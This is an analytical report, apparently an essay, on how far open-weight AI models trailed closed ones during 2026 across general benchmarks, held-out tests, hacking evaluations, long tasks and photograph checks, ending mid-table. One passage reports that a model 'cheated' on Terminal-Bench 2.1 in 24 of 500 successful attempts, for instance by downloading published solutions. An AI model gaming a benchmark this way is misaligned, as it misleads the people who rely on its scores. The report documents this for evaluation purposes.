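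Z.ai responded in February 2026 with GLM-5, which was more than twice the size of its previous flagship. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, it was designed for long agentic tasks and beat every other open-weight model on the Intelligence Index. Lambert complained that every four to six months a new open model sets off excited talk that the gap has never been smaller, and each time the gap turns out to be about six months, as before. Lambert was still surprised that open models had kept up so well, given how much more American companies spend.

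Several good open models then came out in late April. Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. GPT-5.5, the closed leader, scored 60, so the gap was 6 points, down from 13 a year earlier. The gap was larger on some individual tests. On CritPt, which covers research-level physics, GPT-5.5 scored 27% and the three open models scored between 4% and 12%.

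V4 Pro has the shortest lag on the Intelligence Index tracker, at 2.2 months, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. The tracker's figure is a little shaky, because Artificial Analysis revises its index often and a change of a point or two can decide which closed model counts as the match. In April, K2.6 was ahead of V4 Pro on the index. By June V4 Pro must have been ahead, since the tracker counts it as a record-setting release even though K2.6 came out a few days earlier.

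GLM-5.2 followed in June. It was 3.4 months behind on the tracker and six on the benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues.

### July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. So of the two best closed models, K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5 on tests that Moonshot itself chose to publish.

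Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. By Raschka's method, K3 was then about as good as GPT-5.5 and 95 days behind. On Epoch AI's index, its lag grew from 133 days at the announcement to 144 days when the weights were released.

Some experienced observers thought that even this was flattering. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. The post made three arguments:

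- K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because Moonshot trained it on outputs from Claude.
- Much of the improvement came from size. At 2.8 trillion parameters it was the largest open-weight model yet, and a developer can't make such a jump very often.
- Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly where the existing trend for Chinese models would have put it.

The third point is the most telling, because if K3 was on trend, then progress had not sped up. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that K3 was far behind in hacking and mathematics. K3 scored above Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

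Lambert, who had called the gap steady in February, lowered the estimate in the newsletter Interconnects from "the debated 6-9 months" to about three to five months, for reasons that went beyond the scores. Lambert saw R1 as one Chinese company switching to a new kind of model faster than many American ones, and K3 as a Chinese company doing the ordinary things well, with more data, better design and larger scale. Lambert also thought that copying from American models could explain only a small part of K3's success. If Lambert is right, K3 is better evidence than R1 that short lags can be repeated, because R1 depended on a single quick move.

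Alibaba announced the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max the same weekend and promised to publish its weights. The announcement included no independent measurement of the model's lag, and Lambert acknowledged that it might be behind K3. But Alibaba had not previously released the weights of its largest models, so the promise meant that Qwen, already the most downloaded family, would also compete with the top models. By 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers an updated Mozilla report.

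### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models take to match the first leading closed model has roughly halved with each era, from about 17 months in the early era to 8.5 in the reasoning era and 4.8 in the agentic era.

These are only three data points, and at least two are doubtful. The 17-month figure may be too high, for the reason given above. The 4.8-month figure depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the model to beat, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. If we use six months instead, the wait fell by less than a third between the last two eras.

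The measure also leaves out the newer models that closed developers release while open ones catch up, which would matter to a refused customer. It times only how long open models take to reach the model that started an era. In the agentic era, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the early era. When K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April, OpenAI was days away from releasing GPT-5.5.

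Doubleword's *Prediction* calculated the lag separately on 18 benchmarks and found that the average stayed just under five months for the whole period. Doubleword sells AI software. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks grew moderately. This may explain much of the disagreement, because coding is the most visible use of these models and the one where open developers have gained most. Lambert expected them to stay close in coding because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works.

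Mozilla's Arena figures don't show the gap shrinking steadily either. It nearly vanished in February 2025 but was back at 3.3 points in March 2026, because closed reasoning models had pulled ahead again. Epoch AI's two averages, three months and then four, are too close to show whether the lag changed.

There is good evidence that the lag fell sharply around the start of 2025, but much weaker evidence that it has fallen further since. Raschka's estimates of the lag at release fall from 4.3 months for R1 to 3.1 for K3 and 2.1 for K3.1 Pro, but the lag is at its lowest at release and grows until the next one. A state that has to rely on open-weight models also faces the longer lags between releases.

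### The start of December 2026

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The model matched Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before the weights came out. That is the shortest lag of any release Raschka lists. On 3 November the lag on that scale would have been 194 days, unless another open model had already passed K3, so the release cut it by about two-thirds. By 3 December the lag had risen again to 93 days.

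The leading closed model on that date was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points on the Progress Index, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. Fable 5 had at least 323 points when it came out in June, so closed models had gained at most 45 points in about six months. At that rate they need at least four months to gain 31 points, which is longer than the 93-day lag. Raschka's figure is shorter because it counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high as K3.1 Pro, and Fable 5.1 may well have scored higher.

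Doubleword's post had predicted, in its title, that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. It didn't happen.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October and came fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version built mostly on private tests. By December K3.1 Pro had 46 or 47 points, about 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported. The change of tests probably explains the lower score, and it means this gap can't be compared directly with September's three-point gap.

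The best American open-weight model is much further behind. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. A government that won't use Chinese models is therefore about six months behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as one that will.

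## Is the real gap larger than public benchmarks show?

The real gap is probably larger than public benchmarks show, perhaps by several months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, or six under its stricter rule. That spring, the makers of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on held-out ones, whose questions developers can't train on. CAISI used both kinds of test and put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

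The groups used different methods, which explains some of the spread, but the choice of tests probably explains more of it.

### Public tests and held-out tests

The WeirdML team applied the threshold-crossing method to 17 benchmarks and measured about 110 lags. Nine of the benchmarks are public, including GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science exam. The eight held-out ones include WeirdML itself, FrontierMath problems, ARC-AGI puzzles and METR's time horizons.

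On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so one badly made test can't have produced the trend, although the team said only that the agreement "suggests" the trend is real. Stanford HAI (2026) also dates the reopening of the gap to 2025. R1 had matched o1-preview on other tests, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) had already reported an earlier sign of the gap on WeirdML, where no open-weight model had caught up with o1 even after eleven months.

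The measurements are rough. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had every model run in the same way by one independent tester. On the others, some scores came from the developers themselves or from outside submissions, or were doubtful for some other reason. Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed model, made most of the decisions about which lags to discard, and the team overruled it in some cases, always to keep a lag. The finding that open-weight models do worse on held-out tests therefore deserves more trust than the exact number of months.

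### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported that the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks it chose. Those closed models were about two months old. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* gave a similar gap of 2.2 months. But CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro.

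CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine of its 16 benchmarks, with these results:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (held-out) | rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
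| FrontierScience | expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On the last six tests, V4 Pro is practically level with Opus 4.6, and it is ahead on four of them. Someone who had seen only those rows would have agreed with DeepSeek. On the first three, V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind. (CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the rest of that score.)

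Overall, Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale and V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three quarters of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, and its margin of error overlaps with V4 Pro's.

### Why open-weight models do worse on held-out tests

A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark without making the model much better at anything else. The questions and answers are online, so the model may memorise some of them if the developer doesn't filter them out of the training text. The developer can also train the model on similar tasks and keep whatever changes raise the score.

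Closed developers can do all this too, but the WeirdML team's explanation is that open-weight developers do more of it or filter less carefully. The team also noted that the big closed companies have more paying business customers, whose feedback helps them learn what works outside benchmarks. So they guessed that open-weight models are even further behind in real work than on held-out tests. They called this speculation, and it can't be tested with their data.

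Developers also choose which results to publish. scaling01 went through the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 and found that 24 covered vision or agentic work, while none covered hacking, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. By scaling01's calculation, K3 trailed closed models by only about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, and by about five months on a preliminary ECI score.

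Secrecy may not fully explain the larger gap on held-out tests, because those tests also tend to cover different kinds of work. In the WeirdML study, the lag was longest in the category labeled reasoning, but all three benchmarks in that category were held-out, so nobody can tell whether secrecy or the kind of work made the difference. V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking tasks, which came from a university's training platform and which CAISI doesn't count as held-out.

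Comparing results on software tests is slightly fairer, because the tests cover the same subject. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 16 behind on PortBench, which isn't. The gap could be larger on PortBench because DeepSeek trained towards the public test. It could also be larger because PortBench is simply harder, since strong models get similar scores on easy tests.

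### Reasons the held-out lag may be too long

Sending secret test questions to DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own service would reveal them to the developer, so testers often pay to run open-weight models through another company that promises not to keep the data. The WeirdML team does this, and says METR does too, as does Epoch AI for FrontierMath. Sometimes a bug at the hosting company lowers a model's score slightly without anyone noticing. This affects held-out tests most, so it could account for part of the difference between estimates of a four-to-six-month gap and an eight-to-ten-month gap. Developers can make hosting errors too. Interconnects AI reported that errors on Alibaba's own service may have caused some of Qwen 3.5's odd behaviour.

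Hosting is unlikely to be the main cause, because CAISI found a long lag when it ran V4 Pro itself, on cloud chips and with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for mistakes, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, but GPQA questions are short, so the check could have missed a fault that shows up only in long jobs. Cloutier and colleagues also ran open-weight models themselves, with the developers' settings, and found lags of about five to six months on benchmarks they chose.

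Testers also do little to get the best out of a particular model. For the software and hacking tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program, which lets the model call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next. It also capped how much text each model could process per task. These are sensible rules for a fair comparison, but a government planning to rely on V4 Pro for years could build tools around its strengths, train it further on the government's own work, and let it run for longer. Customers of closed models can build tools for them too, so it's unclear how much of the gap this would close.

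A third problem is that closed developers may have seen some of the held-out questions. Testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its developer's servers. The ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used is "semi-private", meaning some outsiders may have seen the tasks, and OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath. If this helped closed models, they reached their scores earlier than they otherwise would have, so the lag measured on those tests is too long.

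### CAISI's interests

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in American AI looking better than Chinese AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as proof of American dominance and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST.

CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. The chart comparing CAISI's results with DeepSeek's shows only tests on which V4 Pro lags, but the eight-month figure also includes the mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

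Committing to a list of tests in advance doesn't make the list fair. CAISI built PortBench and the hacking benchmark itself, and outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI hasn't published the tasks. CAISI also gives each of its five subjects equal weight. Among the nine tests it ran on V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 was the only one for abstract reasoning and the hacking benchmark was the only one for hacking, so each would count for a fifth of the total, and PortBench for a tenth. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst would therefore get half the weight, while the three mathematics tests would share a fifth.

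The same results would give a much shorter lag if mathematics had more weight. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues more generally that a single number does not show which abilities the models have.

Still, CAISI also published findings favorable to DeepSeek. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The WeirdML team, using mostly different tests and a different method, found a lag at least as long as CAISI's on held-out benchmarks. People who publish short lags can have interests too. Mozilla, which estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

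Six to eight months looks like the most defensible range for the gap in spring 2026. The eight-month estimate is CAISI's. CAISI's politics are a reason to check its work, but the main doubt about the estimate is the weighting. Epoch AI gets six months when it estimates which closed model was most likely level with the open one, using an index that includes many public tests.

### Models that closed developers hold back

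All these estimates compare publicly available models. Closed developers have their models for some time before releasing them, and offer some only to selected customers.

The clearest case in 2026 of a developer having a model before the public is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February. Anthropic launched it on 7 April, but only through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. The company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), 105 days after its staff got Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, a point above Fable 5, but warned that the version staff had in February may not have been the one Anthropic launched in April.

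Adding the whole 105 days to the lag would overstate it. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within a point of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, so after 58 days the public could use a model about as good overall, though not necessarily at hacking. Open-weight developers also have delays. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and must have been using it in-house before the announcement. The real gap is larger only by the difference between the two sides' delays. scaling01 guessed that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month.

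There may have been a similar delay that summer. When K3 came out in July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back, because it was legally uncertain whether they could release models with such strong hacking and weapons-related abilities. By 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had both models at the top of its index. If scaling01 was right, then for about seven weeks K3 looked closer to the best closed models than it really was.

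In November, OpenAI offered another model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to security firms and teams it had approved. During tests it turned up 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser that nobody had known about, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A state that OpenAI won't approve has no date when it can expect access, so the capability it lacks can't be measured as a release delay.

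A closed model can also become unavailable after its release. On 16 June, Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points, although Anthropic had switched it off. Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model still available, had 56, and the open-weight V4 Pro had 44. V4 Pro therefore trailed Fable 5 by 16 points and Opus 4.8 by 12.

A model that its developer keeps for internal use makes little difference to a state that has been refused service, since nobody else can buy it either. A model matters more if the developer supplies it to some governments and not others.

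### What happens when the index changes

Artificial Analysis revises its Intelligence Index every few months, replacing tests that have become too easy with harder ones. Each revision can change the gap between two models' scores even when the models stay the same. In April, V4 Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. After the June revision, which gave more weight to agentic tasks, they scored 44 and 55, widening the gap from 8 points to 11.

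In September Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, on which the best models had come to score similarly, and doubled the share of held-out tests to 40% to make the index harder to game. Version 5, in late October, raised that share to 60%. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. But Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models already available to download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

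In November Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65 points, while K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18 in little more than a month. About nine of the extra 15 points came from the change of tests and about six from the new closed model.

ITHome's explanation for the first jump was that hidden questions had squeezed out scores inflated by training on public ones. That seems only partly right. K3.1 Pro's most glaring shortfalls were on two tests:

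- On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions, it scored 37%, against 68% for Opus 5.5.
- On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific tasks done through a command line, it scored 34%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, both belong to the 40% of the index that isn't held out. On a third public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro beat every closed model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, a held-out programming test, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Open-weight models can evidently fall behind on new tests even when the questions are public, perhaps because developers haven't had time to train for them.

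The 18 points are hard to convert into months because that requires knowing when closed models first scored 47, and few older models have a score on the new version. On 2 November, only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's (2026) gallery had one.

For this reason, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) explains, Raschka measures the lag on a fixed scale, the first version of the Progress Index. On that scale, K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind in early December. That was the shortest lag of any release on Raschka's chart, even though the Intelligence Index showed the gap widening abruptly that autumn.

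A fixed scale makes lags comparable across years, but it doesn't remove open-weight models' advantage on public tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index estimates general capability from the company's evaluations, and the company's main index gave most of its weight to public tests until late October. If the Progress Index has a similar mix, the 93-day estimate of the lag is probably too short.

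## Is the lag the same for cyber operations, long autonomous tasks and vision?

The lag differs by ability. In the summer of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones on short hacking problems, nearly seven months behind at attacking a simulated company network, and about seven months behind at spotting mistakes in photographs.

### Short hacking problems

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. On its 70 short problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

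GLM-5.2 matched the February models at every level of difficulty, so its average isn't the result of easy problems making up for much worse results on hard ones. Only eight of the 70 problems are at expert level, though, too few to show a small difference. AISI also repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 problems, letting the models process much more text, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

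CAISI got the same answer with different tests. It found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. It had put GLM-5.2's overall lag at six months, so hacking was one of the model's stronger areas.

AISI describes April's improvements from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest since its testing began in 2023. GLM-5.2 came out two months later with the abilities of a closed model from February. CAISI also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scores models on how serious an attack they can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. AISI warned that its four-month figure doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will make a jump like April's.

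### A whole network

AISI also tests models on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. The main simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts on its own.

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been a leading model for hacking.

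The difference between four months and seven is smaller than it seems, because Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are successive versions of the same model. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. If it had got somewhat further, AISI might have put it four months behind on this test too. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short problems because it has only a few of them, though it says the other networks gave broadly similar results.

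In July, UK AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published its weights:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model achieved the most severe outcome, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

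The testers called these results preliminary. They ran only a few benchmarks on K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it, and they didn't estimate the lag in months. K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which had matched Opus 4.5, so K3 was presumably less than eight months behind.

Long chains of steps magnify small differences in reliability. If a model succeeds at every step with the same probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps with probability *p*^32. K3's one success in ten implies a *p* of about 93%, and the leading models' average of 6.5 in ten implies about 98.7%. At those rates, K3 would complete 12 steps on average and the leading models 26. The real averages were 17 and 28.5, so this calculation is only roughly right.

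This explains why the scores are so far apart, but not why the lag would be longer on a network than on short problems. If only reliability per step mattered, the two lags would be the same, because an older closed model that was as reliable as K3 at each step would get as far as K3 on the network. A longer lag on the network suggests that open-weight models also lack something that only long jobs require, such as the ability to keep to a plan or recover from a dead end. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled for that sort of reason or because they lacked the skill for a particular step.

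The testers also switched off the American developers' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks. If an American company refuses to supply its models, the hacking ability it withholds is therefore mostly in versions that few customers get anyway.

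### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. It used the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Epoch AI first built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores: 157 for GPT-5.4, 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5, 165 for Mythos Preview, and 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

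Lee and Barry counted their six to seven months back from October, while AISI counted its four back from the day GLM-5.2 came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about 127 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due, so by AISI's method GLM-5.3 was also about four months behind.

GLM-5.3 also suggests that open-weight models could at least partly follow April's jump, since it was only 2 points short of GPT-5.5 after four months. But by late October, more than six months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on this index. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

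Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months in the spring, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm measured time horizons on 291 hacking tasks, with help from ten professional security experts. The horizon had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so a lag of the same length meant that open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could.

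Lyptus also found that the horizon depends heavily on how much text a model may process. With ten million tokens (pieces of words) per task instead of two million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, as much as ten months of progress at the recent pace. If open-weight models gain as much from a bigger budget, a state could make up for the lag by spending more on each task. But cheap tokens don't always help. At list prices, a run on AISI's network cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, and V4 Pro got stuck earlier.

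### Long jobs outside hacking

METR's time horizons are the most direct measure of long unsupervised work. Mozilla fitted separate trend lines to METR's results for closed and open models. According to Tom's Hardware, the lines were 4.4 months apart in September 2026, when closed models could handle tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so open-weight models should manage tasks about 57% as long (2^(−4.4/5.5)), or roughly five to seven hours.

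Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months. If the open and closed rates both held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Extending those rates backwards puts open models about nine months behind in September 2025 and about a year behind in January 2025. The September figure is plausible, but the January one is not, because the WeirdML team, whose held-out tests included METR's time horizons, found that the lag was shortest around then. METR has tested far fewer open-weight models than closed ones, so a single strong or weak model can greatly change the estimated doubling time for open models. The 4.4-month lag deserves more trust than the two doubling times.

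METR's measurements are also getting less certain for the most capable models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Estimating a time horizon well requires tasks too long for the model, and somebody has to find out how long each one takes a person.

Other tests of long tasks give conflicting results. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a public benchmark of command-line work. On a leaderboard that gives every model the same tools, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, which was at most about four months old. But on PortBench, CAISI's held-out programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, so its lag was larger on this test, although the secrecy of PortBench's tasks may account for some of the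 difference.

Public benchmarks of long tasks can also count cheating as success. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The team had another AI model review its largest model's 500 successful attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The review found cheating in 24 of them, such as downloading the published solution. Counting those as failures lowered the model's score from 70% to 67%. The team audited only its own model, so this doesn't show whether open-weight models cheat more than closed ones.

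Mantell and Stewart report a test closer to ordinary office work, in which six models each did 11 tasks taken from Epoch's own work, including graphic design, short research reports and data tools. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even on those. This is thin evidence, with only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, but it goes against the idea that open-weight models nearly match closed ones whenever the task is clear.

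### Finding mistakes in technical papers

An analyst might want a model to read a long technical document and find what is wrong with it. The K2 Team built a test of this, MathErrataBench, from 200 research papers, mostly in numerical analysis. It contains 717 errors, most of them taken from corrections the papers' authors later made. Each model read each paper once and listed the problems it found:

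| Model | Weights | Errors found | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 77.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 54.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 53.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 51.5% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 48.8% | 68.1% |

GLM-5.3 is 26 points behind GPT-6 Astra but within 3 points of three other closed models, one of which Anthropic released after GLM-5.3 was announced. GLM-5.3 beat all three on the 47 serious errors.

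The K2 Team didn't penalise false alarms, and Astra listed about 15 problems per paper while the others listed 2 to 7, so Astra's lead is probably smaller than it looks in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 ran at medium effort and GLM-5.3 at its maximum, which favours GLM-5.3. The team tested no closed model from the spring, so the lag can't be estimated in months from these results. They do show that the gap depends heavily on which closed developers refuse access. A customer cut off only by Anthropic would lose almost nothing on this task by switching to GLM-5.3, but one cut off by OpenAI would lose a lot.

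### Photographs

Epoch AI published a test of visual reasoning in September 2026. Its staff took 60 photographs while assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture, making some mistakes on purpose. A model gets a photograph, the official instructions and a zoom tool, and has to identify whether there is a mistake, what it is and at which step it happened. The best score rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra ten months later.

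ITHome reports that Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on this test, was about seven months behind, compared with about 4.4 months on general ability. The 4.4 months is K3's lag on the day Moonshot announced it, so the seven months was probably measured from that day too. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 couldn't take the test because neither accepts images. A state that picked GLM-5.3 for its hacking ability would need a second model to process images.

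Sixty photographs is a small sample. A score of about 40% has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best score was rising about 5 points a month, so luck alone could move K3's lag by a month or more either way. The real uncertainty is larger because the photographs come from only three builds. Epoch AI cautioned that the results may not apply to other physical tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini : lequel repère le mieux les erreurs de montage IKEA ?*. But it thought that matching manuals to real objects was a skill needed for mechanical maintenance, which armies do a lot of.

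### Does the length of the task explain the differences?

The usual summary is that open-weight models have nearly caught up on short, clearly specified work but trail on long jobs. According to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla's July report found that open models matched closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but were behind on reasoning and complex agentic work.

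AISI's results are the best support for this, because the same testers ran the same models on both kinds of task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short problems and nearly seven on the network, while V4 Pro was five months behind on short problems and more than seven on the network. But the results cover only two models and mainly one network, and GLM-5.2's extra lag on the network amounts to a single version of Claude.

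The lag doesn't always grow with task length. K3 was about seven months behind on the photograph test, a short, clearly specified task in which the model looks at one picture and names a mistake. Mozilla estimates a lag of only 4.4 months on tasks lasting several hours. Developers' training priorities may matter as much as task length. Open-weight developers have worked hard on coding, which is close to hacking, while Z.ai and DeepSeek left images out of their leading models.

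Longer tasks probably increase the lag, but nobody has measured well by how much. A military cyber unit would most want to know whether the lag is longer against an opponent who fights back, and there is even less evidence for that. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers of The Last Ones built in a path for the attacker to find.

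## How far behind are open-weight models in training compute, and why does it matter so little?

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, one of the best open-weight models of April 2026, with less than half the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. V4 Pro was therefore more than three years behind in training compute, but eight months behind in ability on CAISI's tests and less on some others. The ability gap is so much smaller because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls very fast, and because later developers can learn from earlier ones.

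### The figures

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI marks each of its estimates Confident, Likely or Speculative. The figures below come from the table behind its May 2026 study of the open-weight lag. Compute is in units of 10^24 operations, and the last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute | Label | ECI |
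|---|---|---|---|---|---|
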